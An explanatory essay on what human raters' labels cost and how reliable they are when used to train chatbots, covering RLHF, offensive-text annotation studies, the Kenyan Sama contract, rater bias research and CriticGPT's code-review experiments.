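# What it costs human raters to judge offensive text, code and technical answers

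## What a rater's label costs and how it trains a model

Companies that build chatbots pay raters (also called "annotators" or "labellers" in research papers) to judge what the chatbots write, and then train the chatbots on those judgments. A label is one rater's judgment of one item. Some raters are doctors or programmers, while lay raters have no special training in the subject they are judging. The cost of a label and its chance of being right depend heavily on what the rater has to look at.

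Two very different items might sit next to each other in a rater's queue. In the first, a user has asked for help with a job application and the chatbot has replied that nobody would hire someone so dim. In the second, a user has asked for a program that stops people double-booking a meeting room, and the chatbot has written forty tidy lines of code with a bug. The program checks only whether a new booking starts or ends during an existing one. If the room is booked from 11 to 12, the program correctly rejects a request for 11:30 to 12:30, but it accepts a request for 9 to 5 because neither 9 nor 5 falls within the existing booking.

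A rater can judge the insult just by reading it, but to judge the program they have to work out what it should do, including in cases the user never mentioned, then follow the forty lines of code and think of the one kind of booking that breaks them. A rater who can't program can do little of this, and even one who can may try two ordinary bookings, see that both come out right, and approve the program.

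### From labels to a trained model

The best-known way of using labels to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI set the usual recipe with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which lists some forty labellers by name in its acknowledgements. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the recipe starts from a model that can already follow instructions and then takes four steps.

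1. Engineers give the model a large set of prompts and sample two or more outputs for each.
2. Raters judge the outputs, usually by saying which of two they prefer. If several raters saw the same pair, someone has to pool their labels, by majority vote for instance. (The philosopher Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this pooling as a step of its own.)
3. Engineers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the raters' judgments and gives any output a score.
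4. The chatbot produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The third step usually uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model then replaces the raters and scores far more outputs than they could read.

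None of the four steps runs the booking program. If raters preferred it to a clumsier program that worked, programs like it will get higher fitted scores, and the last step will produce more of them. Lambert adds that even a careful preference label marks only the best of the outputs on offer, which may all be wrong.

Lambert also says the intuition behind collecting comparisons is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is plainly true of the insult but less certain for the program, since a competent programmer might write a correct version faster than they could find the flaw in someone else's.

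Much of what follows concerns labelling-based fixes, in which people label examples of a fault and a model is trained on the labels to remove it. If a chatbot insults people too often, for example, the company can collect its replies, ask raters to mark the insulting ones, and train the chatbot on the labels until insults become rare. The fix needs raters who recognise the fault when they see it. Labels from people who missed the booking bug would train the model in the wrong direction.

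### The cost of one item

A simple sum gives the price of judging an item:

C = n × t × w + overhead

Here n is the number of raters who judge the item, t is the hours each spends on it, and w is their hourly pay. Overhead is the item's share of the cost of recruiting the raters, testing them and auditing their work.

Raters for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, earned £9 an hour through Prolific, a British platform for online data work. Wages for a test session, a pilot and the main job came to £234, and Prolific's fee added £77.92, a quarter of the total. Altogether, the 5,000 comments cost about $416 to label, or 8.3 cents each. The wages covered 26 hours of work, or under 19 seconds a comment.

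Longer material raises t quickly, even when the task needs no expertise. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 raters took just under a minute on average to judge an item for harmlessness or helpfulness. When they also had to talk through their reasons afterwards, the total rose to about six minutes. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters needed about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard query. That is more than twenty times as long as raters took to judge a TikTok comment.

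Published prices for a single preference label vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose raters spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the labour cost alone at $1.30 to $1.55, dividing a crowdwork bill of at least $60,000, reported in 2022, by the number of samples it bought. Lambert's figure for 2026 is a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a judgment by an AI model. AI companies still buy human labels, and Lambert reports that the leading ones treat them as a competitive advantage.

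Published prices most often leave out overhead, which can be large for skilled work. In Lambert's account, a typical contract costs about $500,000 and delivers labels over six weeks. The buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches because their quality is poor. Buyers of mathematics or coding labels have to reserve raters weeks ahead. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor uses AI to interview applicants and then makes them install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI.

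Some of this overhead is fixed per session, so the overhead per item falls as each rater labels more items. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), the median rater spent 7.9 minutes of a session on things other than labelling. An added step that drew out raters' own experience of the subject raised the median to 18.6 minutes.

### What the money buys

A rater who approves every program after a five-second glance costs very little, so C means little without a measure of how often the labels are wrong. Measuring that requires gold labels, the answers that researchers treat as correct when they score raters. These may come from the researchers themselves, a panel of specialists or a thorough set of tests. Gold labels can be wrong too, which matters more as the material gets harder.

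Suppose the gold labels for 100 programs mark 60 as correct and 40 as faulty. A rater, Ana, approves 50 of the correct programs and 10 of the faulty ones, so she is right on 80 of the 100. Her false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that a rater accepts as correct, is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Some papers call this the false positive rate. It often matters more for training than overall accuracy, because each false approval rewards a fault. A rater who glanced at every program and approved it would still be right on 60 of the 100, but with a false approval rate of 100%.

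Now a second rater, Ben, judges the same programs, also approves 60, and gives the same verdict as Ana on 88 of them. Inter-rater agreement is then 88%, which flatters them, because two people who each approve 60% of programs at random would agree fairly often. Both would approve 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would reject 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so luck alone gives 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

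κ = (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works with more than two raters and with missing labels.

An agreement score of 0.75 is respectable by most conventions, but Ana and Ben may have approved the same ten faulty programs because the same bugs are hard for both of them to see. Agreement is easy to compute because it needs no gold labels, but it can't reveal a mistake that every rater makes. Verification cost is therefore the quantity worth comparing across tasks. It is the time, pay and expertise needed to get a judgment of a stated reliability on one item.

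### What an hour of a rater's time costs in 2026

Recruiters advertise about $50 an hour for generalists who check AI search results for errors, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The jobs Mercor recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour, according to the same report, and up to $350 for psychiatry expertise. In October 2026 PYMNTS, citing a Bloomberg report, listed rates of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $400 for civil rights attorneys.

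These are advertised rates, and they can vary widely between platforms for the same skill. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares each platform's median advertised rate between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The medians range from $30 to $110 an hour for software work, $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing, and $20 to $141 for law. Some of the spread probably reflects where the platforms hire. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), the platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

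Raters tend to earn less. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports Mercor's compilation of figures from salary websites, which puts the average AI trainer at $31 an hour and simple tasks at $12 to $25. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes starting wages of $16 for generalists who rate Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic, and $21 for its "super raters". Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. Unpaid time can also lower the effective hourly rate. One contractor told Bianet that a client had cut the time allowed for each task and that work beyond that limit went unpaid.

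Raters paid as much as the $400 attorney are also rare. Casilli doubts the scale of the shift to experts, and argues in Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ* that highly paid specialists do a small part of the work while ordinary workers do most of it.

The rater's wage understates w for the company buying the labels, though, because the recruiter takes a cut. Dagens PS reports that Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or roughly $1.5 billion a year, and has annualized gross revenue of more than $2 billion. If the two figures cover the same business, about a quarter of the revenue does not go to raters.

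If three lay raters at $16 an hour each spend 20 seconds on the insult described at the start, their labels cost 27 cents before overhead. Three software engineers at $120 an hour, each reviewing the booking program for fifty minutes, cost $300, about 1,100 times as much, and may still miss the bug. At $30 an hour, the lowest platform median for software work, the engineers cost $75, about 280 times as much as the lay raters.

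### Three reasons a check is expensive

A check can be expensive because it takes a long time. A rater may need only literacy and patience to compare two dense answers, or to open twenty sources and see whether each supports the sentence that cites it. The cost comes from the time, t, which a buyer can reduce with better tools or by splitting the work into pieces.

A check can also be expensive because it needs rare knowledge. In ten seconds, a cardiologist might spot a dangerous dose that a lay rater would not notice in an hour. Here t is small, and the money goes on w and on finding the cardiologist. Giving the lay rater more time is a poor substitute, though less so if they can look up the answer.

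There may also be no agreed answer. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's report for CNN, describes how Mercor hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to make a model funnier. The comedians wrote rubrics, the lists of criteria Mercor's experts use to grade a model's output, but the project had difficulty because people laugh at different things. Without a gold label, a false approval rate has no meaning, and a larger n measures more precisely how opinion divides but doesn't settle who is right. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible test of raters' work when they are judging a matter of fact or applying the designers' own standard, but that there is no reason to expect it when their job is to represent what a population thinks.

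Real items often combine these difficulties. The booking program takes a long time to judge and requires some knowledge, but it has a right answer, and one well-chosen booking exposes the fault. Most insults are easy to judge in all these respects, but raters can split evenly over whether a joke is offensive.

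## Labelling offensive text: time, pay and agreement

Every Wikipedia article and user profile has a talk page, where editors discuss their work, and some of these discussions turn abusive. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) studied how often this happens. The English edition had 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015, far too many to read, so they paid crowd workers to label a small share and used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier then labelled the rest.

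Raters answered one question about each comment: "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They could reply that it attacked the person addressed, attacked someone else, only quoted an attack, was abusive in some other way, or was harmless. The researchers had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

Raters first had to answer at least seven of ten test questions correctly. Only about 2% failed, so almost anyone who reads English can do this job.

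In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were attacks according to most of their raters, which gave the classifier few examples to learn from. The researchers added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those were attacks. Altogether, 4,053 raters gave the 115,737 comments nearly 1.2 million labels, with at least ten for each comment.

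### How the labels stretched to 63 million comments

The classifier used only a comment's character n-grams (here, runs of up to five letters), with no information about who wrote the comment or what it replied to. Character n-grams handle misspellings well. A classifier that counts whole words can't use "iddiot" if the word wasn't in its training data, but one that counts runs of three letters can use "dio" and "iot", which it has already learned from "idiot". Character n-grams outperformed whole words in every version of the classifier that the researchers tried.

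Wulczyn and colleagues collected twenty labels on each of 8,000 comments to find out how many raters it would take to match the classifier. They used ten of each comment's labels as the gold label and checked how well smaller groups of the remaining raters could predict it. Their main score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so guessing would score 50%.

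| Who predicts the gold label | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rater | 88.5% |
| Three raters, pooled | 95.5% |
| Five raters, pooled | 97.1% |
| Ten raters, pooled | 98.5% |
| The classifier | 97.2% |

The classifier scored between three raters and five on a second measure, which was how well its predictions ranked comments by the share of raters who saw an attack. The researchers cautiously claimed that it was as good as three raters.

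Labelling each of the 63 million comments three times by hand would have taken 189 million labels, more than 150 times as many as the study bought. *Ex Machina* doesn't report what its labels cost. At the 8.3 cents a comment that the TikTok study paid, they would have cost about $96,000, or about 0.15 cents for each comment in the archive. Labelling the whole archive by hand would have cost $15.7 million at the same rate.

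This approach depends on cheap labels and on abuse having a surface pattern that a program can learn. The low price lets a small team afford a million labels. At $100 a label, which is what one software engineer's fifty minutes on the booking program cost, the same set would have cost $116 million. Because of the pattern, each label helps a program judge thousands of comments that nobody has been paid to read. Without it, the labels would be worth little beyond the comments they are attached to.

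The booking program has neither advantage. Its faulty version and a correct one contain the same variables and comparison signs, arranged slightly differently, and the next program's bug will probably look nothing like this one.

A classifier that is as good as three raters still makes many mistakes. The researchers had to choose the score above which a comment counts as an attack. At their cut-off, the classifier caught 63% of attacks, and 63% of the comments it flagged were attacks. Among 100,000 ordinary comments, about 900 of them attacks, it would catch roughly 570, miss 330 and wrongly flag about 330 harmless ones. The researchers chose this cut-off because the missed attacks and wrong flags cancel out when the aim is to count attacks. If the classifier were used as a rater, though, it would wrongly approve 37% of attacks.

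### Six seconds a comment

A paid annotator set the fastest labelling rate, checking comments from six Reddit forums for personal attacks at about 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) report this rate in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, where they tested whether online platforms could afford to measure how much abuse their automated moderation misses. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how accurate that moderation is.

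This was possible because most attacks contained an open insult or accusation that the annotator could recognise at once. Rude comments took more thought. The annotator counted a rude comment as an attack if it didn't engage with the comment it replied to. Sometimes the annotator had to open the whole thread to see whether a comment was part of an ongoing quarrel.

One of the researchers also labelled 100 of the comments and agreed with the annotator on 96, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.69. Kappa is lower because it discounts chance agreement, which is high when attacks are rare. Two people who each flag about seven comments in a hundred would agree on 87 by chance. If the researcher and the annotator each flagged seven, they chose the same five and disagreed about four other comments. They agreed almost perfectly on harmless comments but much less on which comments were attacks, and a sample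 of 100 is too small for us to conclude much more.

The main survey needed 400 labels per forum, or 2,400 in all, which takes four hours at that speed. It showed that 7% of visible comments on the politics forum were personal attacks and that moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks there. On the legal advice forum, 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, and moderators had removed up to 84% of them.

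Such surveys take longer when the fault is rare, even if each label is quick, because they need more labels. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating how common a fault is to within 20% requires a random sample of 865 labels if one comment in ten has the fault, but 95,941 if one in a thousand does. At six seconds per label, the larger sample would take 160 hours. The researchers cut the number of labels needed by between 15% and 42%, depending on the forum, by having a classifier sort the comments into bands by how abusive they looked and then labelling some from each band.

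### What OpenAI paid in Kenya

From November 2021, OpenAI sent text to Kenya, where workers for the outsourcing company Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. This material was much longer and more disturbing than comments on Wikipedia and Reddit, which are mostly short and harmless. OpenAI used their labels to train a detector, which it built into ChatGPT to catch such text before it reached users. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, drew on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

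OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. The price of a label depends on how many passages a worker got through. Three workers said Sama expected 150 to 250 passages a shift, but Sama said it asked for 70. Perrigo found that junior labellers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior labellers who checked their work took home up to $2. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 but wouldn't say which jobs paid the top rates.

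| | Workers' account, 250 a shift | Workers' account, 150 a shift | Sama's account, 70 a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per passage | 2.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| OpenAI's price per passage | $0.45 | $0.75 | $1.61 |
| Labeller's take-home pay per passage | 5 cents | 8 to 9 cents | 19 to 48 cents |

The total value of the contracts allows a rough check. OpenAI put it at about $150,000, and Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. If that means fewer than 100,000, each passage cost more than $1.50 on average, which is closer to Sama's figure. The workers' figures would also fit if several people labelled each passage.

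Even the lowest of these prices is more than five times what the TikTok study paid per comment, although the labellers earned far less. Much of the difference is due to length, since the passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Most of the rest went to costs other than the labellers' wages. Sama said the $12.50 also covered its premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks.

The price did not account for the harm to the people who read the text. All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read about. A monthly bonus of about $70, on top of a basic salary of $170, was meant to compensate for the explicit material. The workers were entitled to counselling, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to get through more passages. Two said Sama offered only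 group sessions. Sama denied this and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said the reason was a separate project in which OpenAI had asked for images that included illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never meant to collect the worst of these and blamed a miscommunication. Workers said their managers had blamed bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Some workers lost their jobs, and most of the others moved to work without the bonus.

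C, defined earlier as the price of judging an item, does not include this psychological harm because neither t nor w measures it. Tasks usually ranked as harder can also cause less of it. Reviewing the booking program is slow and expensive, but it does not leave raters needing psychological support.

### How far raters agree

The Wikipedia labels look unreliable by the usual standard. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, while the common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Wulczyn and colleagues describe their figure as in line with other crowdsourced studies of abuse.

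Suppose individual raters called 11.7% of the comments attacks, the same share as in the majority verdicts. Two people flagging comments at random at that rate would disagree on about 21% of them. An alpha of 0.45 means that real raters disagreed 55% as often, or on about 11% of comments. On average, two raters gave the same label to nearly nine comments in ten, but most of those comments were plainly harmless.

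Pooling labels repairs much of the damage. If alpha is roughly the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k raters averaged together:

R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α at 0.45, pooling three raters' ratings gives 0.71 and pooling ten gives 0.89. The Wikipedia scores rose similarly, from 88.5% for one rater to 98.5% for ten. Pooling cancels only errors that raters make independently, so it wouldn't help if most of them took a sarcastic remark at face value.

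Labelling a comment ten times at the TikTok price costs 83 cents. Having three engineers review the booking program costs at least 90 times as much.

Raters find it harder to agree when the distinctions are finer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reanalyses HateXplain, a dataset in which raters labelled posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed about 68% of the posts labelled offensive and 36% of those labelled normal.

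The paper attributes the disagreement to raters drawing the line between offensive and hateful in different places. That explains 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, which every rater labelled either offensive or hateful. In the other 545, at least one rater called the post normal. This disagreement matters more to a company that wants to remove all abuse.

### Who the raters are

Some of the disagreement comes from raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts used swear words in a friendly or neutral way, five were written in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. The raters then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes.

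Raters disagreed most about the prejudiced posts. Those who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs saw less racism in these posts (a correlation of −0.57), so beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also saw less racism (−0.44). The raters' own race mattered less. Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59.

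Effects on the other posts were smaller. People with traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), and those with racist beliefs were very slightly more likely to call the African American English posts racist (0.09). In a second experiment, designed to be more like an ordinary labelling job, 173 raters labelled 571 posts, with six labels per post. Raters with racist beliefs again saw less racism in anti-Black posts, and conservative raters found African American English more offensive.

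Sap and colleagues deliberately asked raters for personal reactions and gave them no definition to apply, so their results probably overstate how much raters would disagree if they had detailed instructions. Such instructions don't remove all disagreement, though. Sap and colleagues point to earlier datasets in which the labels were biased against African American English even though raters had detailed definitions.

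Differences between groups look much smaller when researchers average over a large set of comments. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and people who identified as neither. Five raters from each pool labelled each of the same 25,500 news comments. The third pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's, and the difference from the African American pool was not statistically significant. The widest gap was over threats, where the third pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's.

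The pools disagreed in both directions, so averages can hide disputes over individual comments. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Some of these gaps are due to chance, since two groups of five people drawn from the same pool would sometimes differ by a point. But 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. For threats and profanity, which are rarer and which raters scored on a three-point scale, the share of comments with a large gap was below 1%.

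A classifier reproduces its raters' biases along with their judgment. Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, handled about 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to OODA Loop. Sap and colleagues compared its scores for anti-Black posts with their own raters' judgments of racism, and found a correlation of 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they describe the comparison as a pilot. In the Wikipedia study, using 4,053 raters' judgments to label 63 million comments was good value, but it would also spread any bias those raters shared to all the comments. Wulczyn and colleagues raise this doubt about their own study, since they knew little about their raters, who may not have meant by "personal attack" what Wikipedia's editors mean.

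### Abuse without abusive words

Both of those correlations with Perspective's scores are weak, which points to another problem, that prejudice and personal attacks often come in polite language. For example, "Lovely edit, did your carer help you type it?" contains no rude word, and a reader would need to know something about the conversation to be sure the question was not sincere.

Wei and colleagues built a filter from the ten words that best predicted toxicity in 1.7 million news comments. It caught only 33% of the toxic comments, which suggests that much abuse doesn't use the obvious words, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless. Its overall accuracy was still close to 95%, but only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have been 94.1% accurate. A classifier that learns from thousands of letter patterns does much better, but if it sees each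 comment alone, it can't use the rest of the thread.

Human raters also miss veiled abuse when they see a comment out of context or have only a few seconds to judge it. Even with the full context, they can be unsure how to label a text. One Sama worker, reading a story in which a character's consent was unclear, asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document.

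The gap affects training as well as moderation. If raters mark only open insults, a chatbot can score well with replies that are polite but still contemptuous.

### How many raters a comment needs

If raters disagree, a buyer with a fixed budget has to choose between more comments and more raters for each one. Google researchers simulated this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), and two of them gave practical advice based on this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026).

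The simulation concerns labels for testing models, not for training them. It uses real datasets, including 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity, to estimate how the split of opinion varies from comment to comment. It then generates artificial raters whose opinions split in the same way. It also generates Model A, which answers exactly as the human population would, and Model B, which does the same with some random noise added. Model A is therefore better by construction, and the researchers look for the smallest set of labels that would reliably show that Model A is better.

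The answer depends on what "better" means. Suppose six out of ten people call one comment toxic and nine out of ten call another toxic. A majority vote labels both comments toxic. A measure called total variation captures the difference between them by adding up the differences in the shares of people giving each answer: |0.6 − 0.9| + |0.4 − 0.1| = 0.6.

With the toxicity data, a test based on majority votes worked best with one rater per comment and needed 2,500 labels. A test based on total variation needed 1,000 labels but worked best with 120 raters per comment. The pattern was similar for chatbot conversations rated for safety, where the majority-vote test worked best with one rater and the total-variation test with 80.

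Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. The simulations support this if the goal is to measure how opinion is spread, but they support using one rater per comment and labelling more comments if only the majority view is needed.

The exact numbers are less reliable. At 120 raters per comment, a thousand labels cover only eight comments, which is enough to distinguish two artificial models but hardly enough to represent the variety of real abuse. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the most precise estimate of the difference instead of the clearest statistical significance, the best number of raters for the total variation test fell from 120 to five. They also tested only one kind of noise and could not afford to collect new labels to check the results.

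At 8.3 cents a label, 1,000 labels cost $83 and 2,500 cost about $208. Both totals are below the higher estimate for having three engineers review one booking program.

### Disagreement as a difference of standards

Not every disagreement behind the low agreement scores is a mistake, which makes the scores less damaging. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreements that shrink when raters get more context, time or knowledge of the subject from those that remain because raters hold different standards of what is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues argue that toxicity labels should also record the second kind.

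One way to separate mistakes from differences of interpretation is to ask raters to review their disagreements. Annotators did this for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxicity in context. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they still disagreed but accepted that the other person's reading was reasonable.

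In the Wikipedia study, researchers trained each version of their classifier twice, once on the majority verdict and once on the share of raters who saw an attack, so that seven votes out of ten counted as 0.7 instead of 1. Training on the shares worked better every time, even at predicting the majority verdict, which is evidence that the split votes contained useful information.

When labels are meant to represent a population, as in Coyne's account, differences like those between Goyal and colleagues' rater pools are part of the result, and using more raters measures them better. Raters' beliefs become a source of error when they have to apply a company's own policy. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 crowd workers' labels for misogynistic tweets with gold labels that a specialist in anti-discrimination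 law had settled. The workers' politics and sexist attitudes affected how often they matched the gold labels. Screening, clearer instructions and better examples may reduce such errors, but someone still has to decide whose standard the gold labels should reflect.

Whichever standard applies, raters can judge an insult from the text, or at most the thread around it, without running anything or looking anything up. Each additional rater adds information about how people take the remark. Lay raters can't tell whether the booking program works by reading it, so approval from a hundred of them shows only that it looks convincing.

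## Checking whether code is correct

To check a program, a reviewer has to read it and think of inputs that might break it. Often the reviewer also has to run it and look up what its library functions (ready-made code it uses) do.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example only a few lines long. A user wants a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function converts the file's path to its full form, uses startswith() to test whether it begins with "/safedir", and raises an error if it doesn't.

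A reviewer might try three paths and get the right result each time. The function accepts /safedir/report.txt and rejects /etc/passwd. It also rejects /safedir/../etc/passwd, an old trick in which the two dots mean "go up one folder", because it converts the path to its full form, which removes the dots. But it would accept /safedir_private/passwords.txt, which is in a different folder whose name also begins with "safedir".

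The function also mishandles symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside /safedir can point anywhere on the computer, but the function checks only the link's own path, so it accepts the link. To spot this, a reviewer has to know that the library function abspath() tidies the text of a path without following links. Running the program exposes these flaws only if the reviewer has already thought of creating a folder with a similar name or a link that leads outside /safedir.

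CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find such mistakes, pointed out both holes and recommended commonpath(), which compares whole folder names. Using commonpath() closes only the first hole, because the path still comes from abspath(). A reviewer who followed the advice without looking up both functions would approve a program that was still unsafe.

Programmers report checking code more carefully when AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). For AI-written changes, 55.2% said reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for changes written by people. They also trusted test coverage less for AI-written code, and were more likely to run it on their own machine or rewrite part of it as a check.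 These are self-reports, though, and people may check less when they are busy.

### The CriticGPT study

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to find out whether a model could help raters spot mistakes. It was a version of GPT-4 that read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique of the answer. Each critique quoted parts of the answer and described what was wrong with them. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using contractors' rankings of critiques.

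The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, usually because the task was broken or not in English. They took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique, although the programs were short. Answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps thirty or forty lines of code.

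McAleese and colleagues tested reviewers on two sets of faulty programs. To make the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. One altered function was supposed to make several separate empty lists, but it made a single list and referred to it several times, so adding an item to one would add it to all. Contractors were also supposed to check that a model critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, though OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly.

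The second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which earlier raters had noticed and marked down. These bugs are more realistic than the inserted ones but easier to find, since someone had already found them.

Contractors then compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug, and nobody rated their own critique. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 62.8% of the time for ChatGPT's natural mistakes and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs.

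CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, although McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a bar chart. Each bug had to be one that a model critic had missed at least once, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. But CriticGPT, unlike the human reviewers, had trained on bugs of the same kind.

After reading the human critiques, the researchers gave three main reasons people did worse. Most importantly, contractors working alone wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the knowledge a task needed, for example of a particular Python library. Finally, some of the inserted bugs were hard to see.

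Clearer instructions might help with the first problem. The second is harder to solve by hiring, because someone with five years of Python experience may not know the library the code uses. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely beat the models, but point out that their sample represents the experienced contractors OpenAI actually used. Those contractors are the relevant group for estimating the cost of labels.

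Even judging the critiques was difficult. Contractors agreed relatively well about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, but they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when nobody had told them what was wrong with the program.

### Invented bugs and assisted reviewers

Model critics also report bugs that don't exist. Their critiques listed many more false or trivial problems than human critiques did, though CriticGPT's listed fewer than ChatGPT's. In the file-path program, for example, CriticGPT flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them. A critic that flags more problems tends to catch more real bugs but also raises more false alarms.

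False alarms add to the cost because someone has to check them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built a later code reviewer at OpenAI, express the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Suppose a comment reporting a bug has a 50% chance of being right, and catching the bug would save $100. An engineer paid $120 an hour needs fifteen minutes to check the comment, which costs $30, and a false alarm costs another $10. The comment is then worth $50 − $30 − $5 = $15 on average. If its chance of being right falls to 30%, it is worth $30 − $30 − $7 = −$7, and the engineer would be better off without it.

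OpenAI also tested contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time. The edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than unaided ones did and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but they weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own, so they mainly contributed by filtering.

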